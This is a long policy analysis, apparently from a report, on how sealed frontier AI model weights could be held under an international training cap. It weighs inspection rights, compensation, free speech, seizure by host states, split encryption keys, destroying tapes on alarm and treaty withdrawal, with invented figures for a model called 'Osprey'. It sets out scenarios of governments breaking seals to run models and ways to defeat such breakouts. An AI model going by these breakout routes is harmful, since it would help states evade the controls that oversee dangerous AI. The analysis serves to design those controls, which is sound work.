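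The United States faced the same objection over the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The 1998 law that put it into effect lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. If a site's owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must show probable cause, as in a criminal case.

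The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't allow reservations to its articles, so Congress put exemptions for the United States into domestic law. Critics warned that other countries would copy them. Even so, inspectors have visited American chemical plants since 2000, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023.

That record is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the president's power to refuse, which matters most in challenge inspections, which states have been very reluctant to request. Chemical inspectors could also count shells as they were destroyed, whereas inspectors for Osprey would have to check that nobody opens a file.

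| Exemption | Effect on national custody | Effect on international custody |
|---|---|---|
| A's president may refuse an inspection | Could defeat it: A keeps inspectors out and has Osprey running within half an hour to two hours | Can't close the vault in country B, but protects hidden copies in A |
| No samples may leave A | Little harm if inspectors can test files on site and send out fingerprints and the seal's signal | Blocks the transfer itself if "samples" includes weights |
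| Inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects | Harmless at the vault if the owner has consented in advance, but slow elsewhere | Slow wherever inspectors search for copies in A |

Negotiators who want national custody should accept a ban on exporting samples, which does most damage to international custody, but insist on access for inspectors, because the power to refuse them does most damage to national custody. A could keep a right of refusal at its military laboratories, for example, but not at the vault. If A refused entry to the vault anyway, the agreement could treat the refusal as a broken seal and require A to switch off its large AI clusters until inspectors got in.

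For international custody, the treaty should state that weights, key shares and their accompanying records aren't samples. A would still want to protect its laboratories from prying. The convention allows for this through managed access, in which staff may cover equipment, shut down computers and put papers away before inspectors enter. This would work less well in a search for weights, because the file might be on a computer that staff had shut down.

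China would presumably demand the same exemptions as the United States. American senators would then have to decide whether they could accept a Chinese official refusing entry to a vault in Shanghai.

### Taking private property

Osprey's owner is a company, and so far the bargaining has been between governments. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation", normally the fair market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a company's trade secrets as property under this rule. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the rule protects movable goods from physical seizure as fully as land. (The goods were raisins.)

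If the US government made a company give its weights to an international authority and delete the originals, a court would very probably call that a taking. Letting the company keep legal title would do little to change that, since it would have lost possession and every use of the model.

Whether the government must compensate owners for sealing the weights at home is a closer question. A rule that only limits what owners may do with their property often requires no compensation. Courts usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders could keep eagle feathers they already owned but could no longer sell them, and the Supreme Court found no taking. But foreign guards living in a company's building look more like a physical occupation, for which the government usually has to pay.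 The government could avoid occupying the building by renting a site from a willing landlord, although moving the only usable copies there might itself be a taking.

The compensation a government owes could vary greatly depending on how a court views the ban and the transfer. Suppose, with invented figures, that buyers would pay $6 billion for the model Osprey while its owner can run it, but only $300 million once the agreement bans its use, for the chance that the ban will end one day. If a court treats the ban as ordinary regulation and the transfer as a separate taking, the government owes $300 million. If the court treats them as one project, it may ignore the fall in price that the project caused and award $6 billion. For forty such models, the total would be $12 billion or $240 billion.

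Congress should settle the method of valuation before anyone moves a tape. It could offer a fixed payment to companies that give up their claims, and leave the remaining claims to the courts. The chemical weapons law again provides a precedent, since it lets owners sue the United States for compensation if international inspectors, who have immunity, take their property.

China's constitution also lets the state take private property in the public interest and provides for compensation, but a Chinese company is much less likely to sue Beijing over a treaty. The property objection is therefore mainly American, and it makes international custody more expensive but doesn't rule it out. A government reluctant to spend $240 billion might reasonably choose seals at home for that reason alone.

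### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment forbids the US government to abridge freedom of speech, and a treaty can't override it. If weights are speech, then sealing them stops the owner from publishing that speech. American courts have long been very suspicious of requiring government permission to publish.

Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would hold that the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly work as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly expects the amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. But an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear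 claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. It doubts that a chatbot's answers are messages from any human being, but accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein's argument seems strongest for a sealed model, because no human reads a trillion numbers for their meaning, and the agreement would restrict Osprey because of what it can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. It would also be odd for a closed developer to claim a right to publish a file it has spent heavily to keep secret.

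Still, it would be reckless to base a treaty on a guess about how the Supreme Court would rule. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, even though it's unclear whether weights are speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what these protections could be. The Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film deserved no protection, and it required a judge to decide promptly.

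Osprey would let a company that objected to sealing get a hearing within weeks, while the file stayed encrypted. The government would have to show that the model was above the cap and that a weaker measure wouldn't be enough. A judge could examine the evidence in private.

This objection applies to both arrangements, because Osprey's owner can't publish the model under either. It may hurt international custody slightly more. Under strict scrutiny, the company could argue that the government didn't need to make the company delete its copy, because a seal at home would have been enough. The government could correctly reply that a seal can't prevent a breakout, but it would then be arguing in court that nobody should trust it with the file.

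### Obeying a body that nobody elected

An international council could keep an American model locked even if Congress, the president and most voters wanted it open. That sounds like a serious loss of self-government, but any treaty limits self-government to some degree, and a government that accepts a training cap has already agreed to limit its freedom to reverse course.

There is a more specific reply if A has a veto over the key. Under the 6-of-7 rule, foreigners can't open Osprey without A, so the council's only power over A is to refuse. Under national custody, the council's role can be even smaller, because A keeps the file and inspectors only report on it. The sovereignty objection therefore hurts international custody more.

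In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. The nuclear test ban treaty failed in 1999 with 48 votes in favour. A president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, which is how the United States joined the World Bank and the World Health Organization. A president could also promise national custody without asking Congress, but the next president could easily drop the promise. The president would also still need legal authority to make an unwilling company seal its models.

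American courts might not enforce decisions the council makes later. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the member countries agreed on limits for the pesticide methyl bromide. An environmental group sued to enforce those limits, but in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) a federal appeals court refused, partly because treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional questions about handing lawmaking power to an international body.

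A custody treaty should contain the important rules from the start, and Congress should enact them along with it. If the council later lowered the cap and added twenty models to its list, Congress would probably have to vote again. That would slow the council down, but senators could truthfully tell voters that foreigners cannot rewrite American law.

China's approval would come from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which is unlikely to reject a treaty the leadership wants. Beijing itself would object to a council in which the United States and its allies could outvote it, but C's veto over the key removes most of that objection.

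### States with no model to seal

Most countries have no frontier developer and so no weights to place in custody. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes their current choice as between "dependency and weakness". Relying on American or Chinese models risks data theft, worse terms of trade or a sudden loss of service, while avoiding them may leave a country behind economically and militarily. MacCarthy warns that after the June directive, other governments will hesitate to depend on American models that "might vanish overnight".

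A cap would rule out the joint frontier model that the *Blueprint* proposes as a remedy. These countries would be promising not to build something that the United States and China had already built, for as long as the cap lasted. Under national custody, the two powers would also keep their old models in their own buildings and could have them back in use in half an hour.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiated towards disarmament, and required the other members never to acquire any. India refused to join, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". Sealed weights are formally less unfair, since A and C may not use them either. But Brazil or Indonesia could fairly object that in a crisis A and C could break their seals and use the weights, while other countries would have none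 to use.

These countries can't stop a deal between Washington and Beijing, but they can weaken it. Some could host data centres outside the agreement. They could also hire the researchers. By the *Blueprint*'s count, 87 of the 100 most-cited people in AI come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. China has started to court these countries. According to Xinhua, its Commerce Ministry promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects, shared technology and common rules.

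International custody is clearly better for non-host states if they get real votes. If A and C insist on national custody, three neutral countries could still hold key shares for the files in both vaults. The authority could also hire inspectors from countries without models and share any medical or scientific results from supervised use. These measures wouldn't give Brazil a frontier model, but they would give it much more than observer status, because A and C couldn't reopen their declared copies by themselves.

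### Does sovereignty come before verification?

A, C and the non-host states will ask for concessions to their sovereignty, and some of these would make cheating harder to detect. Finke tentatively ranks sovereignty above verifiability in a related problem, choosing the conditions under which states should raise or lift a cap. In Finke's order of priority, such a condition should track the real danger from AI (accuracy), leave governments room to decide for themselves (preservation of sovereignty), be easy for everyone to check (verifiability) and resemble something that has worked before (precedent).

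Finke thinks governments may change their minds about AI quickly and will want a plausible way out. They are more likely to violate an agreement that doesn't give them one. The ranking assumes that the parties can't shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so little besides reputation holds them to their promises. Finke also expects sovereignty to matter less to governments that fear AI more, just as governments that feared nuclear war accepted IAEA inspections they might otherwise have resented.

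The argument is reasonable for lifting a cap. If the parties disagree about whether AI has become safe enough, the cap can stay in place while they hold another conference. But if a seal is broken, they have to respond before they could hold one.

The hiding inequality shows when a concession to sovereignty does harm. Suppose A would gain 2 from a copy that stays hidden and lose 6 if caught. Inspectors then need more than a 25% chance of finding the copy to deter A, and with free access they have a 40% chance. If A wins the right to refuse inspections and hides the copy at a site where it can use that right, the chance falls to 20% and cheating becomes worthwhile. If the gain were 1 and the loss 9, the threshold would be 10%, and a 20% chance would still deter A.

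So Finke's ordering doesn't apply to custody without changes. Negotiators should first work out how much checking they need to deter cheating, and refuse any concession that would leave them with less. Above that level, sovereignty can come first, because extra inspections add little and may lose the agreement the 67th vote it needs in the Senate.

It also matters which part of sovereignty a government wants to keep. Finke is mostly concerned with a state's freedom to leave an agreement when its judgement changes. A state that announces its departure at least warns everyone else, whereas one that stays in and turns inspectors away can open Osprey while its rivals still believe the seal is intact. A custody agreement can therefore be fairly generous about letting states leave, but it should be very strict in requiring members to admit inspectors.

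## Guarding against seizure by the host state and withdrawal

Even a government that admits every inspector may one day want the model in the vault for itself. It could send police to seize the tape. More quietly, it could order whoever holds the weights to run them, forbid anyone to move them, or leave the treaty while the vault is still on its soil. A defence against one of these acts may not work against another.

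In the table, Osprey is either under seal in country A, which has the key, or in an international vault in country B.

| Act | National custody in A | Vault in B, key also in B | Vault in B, key shares abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the files | A already has them | B can read Osprey | B gets a file it can't read |
| Compelling the holder to use them | A orders its own company to open the safe | B has to coerce foreign staff who have immunity | Staff can't obey, because they have no key |
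| Freezing access | Little effect, since the file was going to stay there anyway | B can block a return to the depositor | B can still block a return |
| Leaving the treaty with the deposit | A keeps a working model | B keeps a working model | B keeps an unreadable file and some bargaining power |

Keeping the key shares abroad helps against everything in the table except a freeze. Freezes deserve particular attention because governments have recently frozen very large amounts of each other's money and gold.

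### Russia's reserves in Belgium

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, holds securities for banks and governments around the world. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union froze the Russian central bank's reserves, most of which were at Euroclear. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) puts its sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion, out of a balance sheet of €241 billion. The figure was €204 billion by the end of September, according to РИА Новости's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026).

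At first, all the member states had to agree every six months to renew the EU's freeze on the Russian central bank's assets, so a single government could have ended it. In December 2025, the Council of the European Union removed that risk with *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which bans any transfer of the assets until Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. Ministers adopted it by majority vote, using an emergency power intended for economic difficulties. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is really foreign policy and exceeds the EU's powers. The Russian central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

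Russia still owns the assets, and the regulation describes the ban as temporary and reversible. But when Russian securities mature, the cash stays at Euroclear and earns interest. The regulation states that this cash doesn't belong to the Russian central bank. By July 2026, Euroclear had paid the EU about €6.6 billion from the profits.

A host could treat Osprey similarly, respecting the company's ownership of the weights but claiming the answers the model produces. A custody agreement should therefore cover anything made from the weights, including the model's answers and any smaller models trained on those answers.

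Russia's lawsuits have achieved little so far. A Moscow court ruled against Euroclear on 15 May 2026, and another rejected its appeal on 16 July. The award is 18.2 trillion roubles, about $233 billion (Reuters, *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*). The regulation forbids EU courts to enforce such judgments, but Russia could pursue Euroclear's assets in countries such as China or Kazakhstan. Euroclear has sued in Belgium to block enforcement (Landauro, *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*).

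In November, Russia's central bank asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to collect documents from Euroclear. Its lawyers complained that an EU regulation had undergone "miraculous changes" that summer on legal points they had already raised, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). Whether or not anyone coordinated those changes, a depositor who relies on the host's courts faces an opponent who can change the law. This is another reason to send disputes about weights to outside arbitrators.

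### Why Belgium left the money alone

The EU came close to using the reserves themselves in 2025, when it considered turning them into an interest-free loan for Ukraine. Belgium led the opposition, fearing ruinous lawsuits and doubting that other members would share the cost. The member states agreed on an ordinary €90 billion loan instead (The Brussels Times, *EU*, 2026). The European Central Bank also worried that foreign governments would move their money out of the euro (Liboreiro, *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?*, 2026).

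Supporters of using the Russian money held in Belgium want to move it to a custodian controlled by the EU as a whole. Dixon, Buchheit and Singh (2026), in *EU should move Russian account out of Belgium to gain strategic options*, argue that this would remove Belgium as a target and let the EU act very quickly. They compare the move to "placing a gun on the table". They also insist that it wouldn't be confiscation, because Russia would remain the beneficial owner.

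One of their precedents is less reassuring. Liboreiro reports that they cite a March 2003 US decision to move $1.7 billion of Iraqi state assets to an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The executive order behind it, "Confiscating and Vesting Certain Iraqi Property", gave the US Treasury ownership of the money.

Belgium left the deposit alone largely because Russia could hurt Belgium. An international custodian with no territory and complete immunity has less to fear, so its members may find it easier to agree to use what it holds. The legal protections that keep country B out of the vault should therefore be combined with a split key that the members can't assemble without the depositor's share.

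A vault in an EU country would have another weakness, because the EU can change the host's law against the host's wishes. Dixon and colleagues see this as an advantage for Belgium, which could tell Russia that the EU had left Belgium no choice, but a depositor would see it as a risk. If country B belongs to the EU, the EU should sign the host agreement too.

The plan has made little progress. In August 2026 a senior EU official saw no willingness among members to reopen the question, but in September several governments began pushing for it again. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that no amount of capital would let the company survive a unilateral confiscation, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). She added that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the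 rule of law.

### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold, worth about $1.95 billion in 2020. *Deep in the vaults* notes that the price of gold has more than doubled since. The bank refused Venezuela's 2018 request for the return of part of the gold, citing rules against money laundering, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026).

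In early 2019, Britain backed the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. According to DW, each man appointed a board for Venezuela's central bank, and the two boards sent conflicting instructions to London.

British courts then had to decide who the customer was. The High Court ruled against Maduro's board in 2020, the Court of Appeal overturned that decision, and the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal in 2021, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. The Supreme Court held that judges had to accept the British government's choice of president. In 2022 the High Court refused to recognise the Venezuelan judgments on which Maduro's board relied. Guaidó's allies dissolved the interim government a few months later, but the gold stayed at the Bank of England.

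American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain wanted to keep up pressure for a transition to democracy, according to WWBL. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June, its acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, demanded the gold to pay for relief, Egypt Independent reports. In August an opposition politician described an agreement to send it through accounts at the US Treasury and spend it on reconstruction.

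Britain never confiscated the gold, but doubt about who was entitled to collect it was enough to keep it there for eight years. Unlike gold, a model loses most of its value if public models overtake it while it is held. Country C would need its own model back within hours if A broke the agreement, but even a very fast court would take weeks.

The treaty should name the person or office that may collect each model, but Venezuela's central bank had a clear right to its gold held abroad and still couldn't get it. A second encrypted copy in another country is better protection. If B's courts froze the tape held there, the authority could return C's model from the other vault.

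### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

A government can also take control of a company's decisions without taking its property. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, because he feared that essential technology and production would leave Europe. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions.

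The Dutch state took no shares or factories, but within days an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive over suspected mismanagement and put nearly all the shares under an outside administrator.

China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

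The most worrying part for weights is that the minister needed only an old law about scarce goods, which officials applied to a purpose its drafters can't have had in mind. A host agreement that only banned confiscation would leave this route open, so the agreement should also forbid the host from giving the custodian orders or replacing its managers.

China could retaliate because one necessary step in making the chips took place there. Key shares held abroad give depositors similar leverage over a host state without disrupting carmakers.

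### Orders to AI developers

Under national custody, the holder is usually a company subject to its own government's orders. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defence. The act also let the government requisition property until that power lapsed in 1953.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that officials had threatened both to invoke the act and to declare the company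 a risk to the military's supply chain. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because officials were calling Claude essential while calling Anthropic a danger.

Anthropic refused, and the department didn't invoke the act. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

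The dispute concerned models already in service, so it is only weak evidence about sealed ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to supply something it doesn't sell. Still, the department went from a meeting to an ultimatum in a few days, and few companies would want to rely on resisting as firmly as Anthropic did. A company without the key can't give in to such pressure.

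Taking the files outright would be legally harder. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. Osprey's owner might also get its tape back, but by then the government could have made thousands of copies.

Foreign depositors have less protection. Since 2001, American law has let the president confiscate a foreign country's property in the United States if that country has taken part in hostilities against the United States. The 2003 order on Iraqi property relied on this power. Congress can also override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, although courts look for a clear statement that it meant to. In 1988 a judge found no such statement in a new law against the Palestine Liberation Organization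 and refused to close its mission to the UN in New York.

A Chinese developer would find it even harder to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property.

A power to shut models down is much less of a threat to a deposit, since a sealed model is already off. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, has brought shutdown powers into the same debate. Such a power could even help a custody agreement that requires A to turn off its large AI clusters after a seal breaks, because A's government needs legal authority to give that order.

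### Would foreign shareholders protect the weights?

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Nick Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI sell shares to investors around the world, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks this would make it harder for the home government to seize the companies.

Senators, pension funds and wealthy families who own part of a company would lose money if the state nationalised it, so they have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. They would also worry about weakening the property rights that protect the rest of their wealth. Bostrom compares this to the way multinational companies bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with uncertain legal systems. Foreign governments with a stake might also feel less need to sabotage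 the company or race against it.

Bostrom suggests three safeguards in addition to shareholders. The company could keep some of its data centres and weights abroad, so that its home government couldn't seize all of them. Several countries could hold keys that the data centres need to keep running, with no single country able to shut the centres down. The home government could also promise in laws or treaties not to nationalise the company.

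The Euroclear case gives this argument some support, since concern about scaring off foreign investors helped stop the EU from spending Russia's money, though it didn't prevent the freeze. At Nexperia, foreign ownership was part of the reason for the intervention. Bostrom's shareholders would be far more varied than a single Chinese parent company, which should help, but a government that fears foreign influence may not make that distinction in a crisis.

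MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, are more pessimistic about private companies. They expect a government to monitor a company that is becoming extremely powerful and to take control by force if necessary. Bostrom partly shares this concern, because AI companies could make enormous profits while employing few people and taking work from many others, which may make them easier political targets than arms manufacturers. Other critics doubt that any government can bind itself not to interfere. Bostrom replies that investors still buy large quantities of American bonds, which suggests they expect the US government to keep its financial promises.

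These arguments apply to companies that are selling something. A sealed model earns nothing, so foreign ownership protects it much less. In the earlier invented valuation, Osprey was worth $6 billion in use but only $300 million under seal. If foreigners owned 40% of the company, their share of the sealed model would be worth $120 million, too little to restrain a government that thought it was about to lose a war.

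Shareholders might also welcome the government's plans. If A offered the full $6 billion for the right to run Osprey, they would gain $5.7 billion by agreeing. Wide ownership protects investors from seizure without compensation, but C worries that somebody will use the model, whether or not A pays for it.

### Safeguards, from strongest to weakest

The best safeguard is to keep the file encrypted and hold enough of the key shares abroad that the host can never decrypt it alone. The host then couldn't run the model even if it raided the site. This safeguard also works under national custody, provided A gives up sole control of the key. If A broke the seal, it would have the file within minutes but couldn't decrypt it without key shares held abroad.

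The host could still pressure those who hold shares of the key. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that countries might obtain weights from a leading AI project by threatening to go to war or to cut off chipmaking supplies. The same threats could work on a small country that holds a share. The holders should therefore include countries that the host can't bully, which is much easier to arrange when the host is small.

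Choosing a host with few AI chips offers limited protection, because almost any government could afford the sixteen chips needed to run Osprey. A shortage of chips would only limit how many copies the host could run at once, and the host could also give the weights to an ally with more chips.

Rivals could store their models on each other's territory, so that if A seized C's model, C could seize A's in return. This works best when the models are of similar value. Suppose A's model, Osprey, would be worth 6 to C, while C's best model would be worth only 1 to A. C would gain far more than A if both sides seized the models they held, so the exchange would restrain A but not C. Encryption reduces the danger, but it leaves each side mostly with the threat of destroying or withholding the other's file.

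Governments have tested mutual threats of this kind with assets held abroad. European companies had a great deal of property in Russia in 2022, and the EU froze Russia's reserves anyway. In its regulation, the EU complains that Russia has seized European companies' assets or forced their sale.

Agreed penalties are another possible deterrent to a raid. The hiding inequality rests on the assumption that others might catch a cheat before it gains anything, but in a raid the host gets the model first and is punished later. If the host can open the file, the penalty must therefore outweigh the whole gain. A small country might place a large deposit in a foreign bank and lose it automatically if it entered the vault. It is hard to think of a sum that would deter the United States or China if either expected a decisive military advantage.

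Penalties have had mixed results recently. China's export ban led a Dutch minister to suspend an order in under seven weeks. Russia has lacked access to more than €200 billion for over four years and is still fighting in Ukraine. Penalties seem to work when they start quickly and the target government loses little by reversing its decision. Neither condition is likely to hold once a host has decided it needs Osprey.

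### Destroying the weights when the alarm sounds

The vault could also destroy its tapes as soon as a break-in alarm went off, but this should be the last resort because most alarms are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vault has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year and a 0.1% chance of a real raid. About fifty of every fifty-one alarms would then be false. A vault that destroyed its tapes at every alarm would have roughly a 40% chance of losing Osprey to a false alarm within ten years.

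A rival could also set off the alarm on purpose. C might be able to get rid of Osprey without stealing anything, just by flying a small drone or cutting a power line, and A would have trouble proving who was responsible.

A second vault would greatly reduce the risk of losing the tape to false alarms. If one vault destroyed its tape, the other could supply a replacement within a month. The chance that false alarms destroyed both tapes before the first was replaced would be about 0.4% over ten years. That assumes the two alarms fail independently, so the vaults shouldn't use the same sensors or software.

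Destroying the tape adds little protection once it is encrypted and the key shares are abroad. It would mainly protect against a host that hoped to collect the shares later or break the cipher in ten years. The destruction may also be incomplete. When Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, staff shredded as many secret papers as they could, but the Iranians later pieced many of them back together.

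The safer design lets an alarm lock the vault and alert the key holders, but leaves destruction to people. Guards from A, C and a neutral country could carry it out together if they agreed that a raid was under way. Key holders abroad could also destroy their shares, which would make the stolen tape permanently unreadable. They shouldn't do so unless a second copy exists under a different key.

### An American, a Chinese or a neutral site

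The comparison below covers a vault that holds both American and Chinese models. Nobody has built such a vault, so the comparison is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Site | Temptation to seize | Ability to use the weights | Ability to defend the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High in a crisis, mainly to recover its own models | Greatest in the world | Very strong |
| China | Very high while American models are better | Strong, though it has fewer chips | Very strong |
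| Small neutral state | Low, unless a great power leans on it | A few copies, or more with help | Weak without allies |

The United States could use seized weights most easily. It has most of the world's AI computing power, and the engineers who built the American models live there. It would gain less from the Chinese weights, but its police could seize the American ones.

China has more to gain from the vault's contents because the most valuable files would be American. A seizure could give it, within hours, the lead that the cap had stopped it from building. American negotiators would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese site unless they were sure of the encryption.

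A small neutral country would struggle to turn the weights into power, and seizing them would put its trade and reputation at risk. Belgium's caution over the Russian money is encouraging. But small hosts are vulnerable to outside pressure. The EU's regulation lists Belgium among the countries whose airspace intruders violated in autumn 2025, and treats those incidents as part of Russia's campaign against Europe. A country that hosts Osprey might face drones, cyberattacks or a quiet threat to its energy supply.

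The choice of host country depends mainly on where the decryption key is held. If whoever takes the tape can read it, a small country is a dangerous place to keep it, because several governments could overpower the guards. If the key shares are held abroad, a thief gets an unreadable file, so the host's weak defences matter much less and its lack of ambition outweighs them. Two small hosts in different regions would be better than one, since a freeze or a raid would then affect only one copy. They should belong to different alliances, because otherwise the same government might be able to pressure both.

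### Four months' notice

A government can also gain access to deposited weights by giving notice that it is withdrawing from the agreement. Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that saw construction begin could leave in time to stay ahead.

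Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the 1991 START treaty required six, and the Paris Agreement on climate requires a year.

Four months, though, is at least 1,400 times as long as A would need in a breakout to get Osprey running if it had the key. The notice period gives rivals four months to prepare only if A leaves the seal intact until the last day, and a government in a hurry may break it sooner.

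If A does wait, whether four months is enough for C depends on what C needs to do. Getting its own sealed model back takes a day or two. Training a new one takes about 100 days, which fits within the notice period if C already has a suitable data centre and the treaty frees it from the cap as soon as A gives notice. If C has to build the data centre first, construction and training would take more than seven months even at the fastest building speed. The notice period can be short if every member is sure of getting its old models back, but should be much longer otherwise.

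Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of catching up. Omitting it would make departure unlawful, which has some value, but it wouldn't make Osprey harder to open.

### What happens to the deposit

The treaty has to settle whether the authority returns a departing member's model, destroys it or keeps it. Returning it makes governments more willing to join, because they know they can recover what they gave up. But it also rewards leaving, since A would have a strong reason to leave first if it could collect Osprey while C's model stayed in the vault.

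Destroying the weights removes that reward, but A would have no model to bring back when the cap was lifted, and its company would want compensation. A government that expected this might hide a copy before joining. If A had already hidden one, destroying the declared file would harm only the owner.

Keeping the model sealed after state A withdraws is the most cautious choice. State A would lose nothing it could lawfully have used as a member, and it could still withhold its key share to stop others from opening the file. But a government might hesitate to sign an agreement that would keep its property, perhaps for decades, after it left.

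A reasonable compromise is to keep all the models sealed during the notice period and then return them to their owners on the same day. A would recover Osprey, but C would also have its own model ready. If inspectors had caught A cheating, the authority would return the other members' models at once and keep A's. The compromise works less well when Osprey is far better than anything C has. C might then insist that the authority keep Osprey for as long as the cap binds the remaining members.

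National custody needs a stricter rule, because the deposit is already in the departing country. Once A gives notice of withdrawal, it should have to let inspectors take the encrypted tape to another country within a week. If A refused, the other members would treat the refusal as they would a broken seal. They couldn't make A comply, but they would learn what it intended in a week instead of four months.

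In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to adopt a similar rule, reserving the right to demand the return of equipment and material from any country that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Returning a tape is much easier than returning a reactor, but A could copy the tape first, so the rule is much more useful if A has never held the whole key.

Country B might instead want the vault removed while staying on good terms with everyone. The host agreement's longer notice period, ideally the 24 months that Luxembourg gives Estonia, should still apply even if B leaves the custody treaty sooner. The authority should move the tapes out early in that period, while B's government is still cooperating.

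A custody treaty should also restart the full notice period whenever a state cancels its notice of withdrawal, so that the state can't count the time already elapsed toward a later withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it argued that it needed to wait only one more day. Governments still disagree about whether it legally left.

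The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has another rule worth copying. A member must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so the rule hasn't been seriously tested. It would still suit sealed weights, because a government is most likely to want Osprey back during a war.

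The agreement may also expire. Finke suggests an initial five-year term, followed by a two-year extension if the parties can't agree on conditions for relaxing the cap but choose to continue. If they choose to end it, the authority would have to return all the models to governments that had just failed to agree. The treaty should set in advance a single day for returning the tapes, and inspectors should stay in place until every depositor has confirmed that its file opens.
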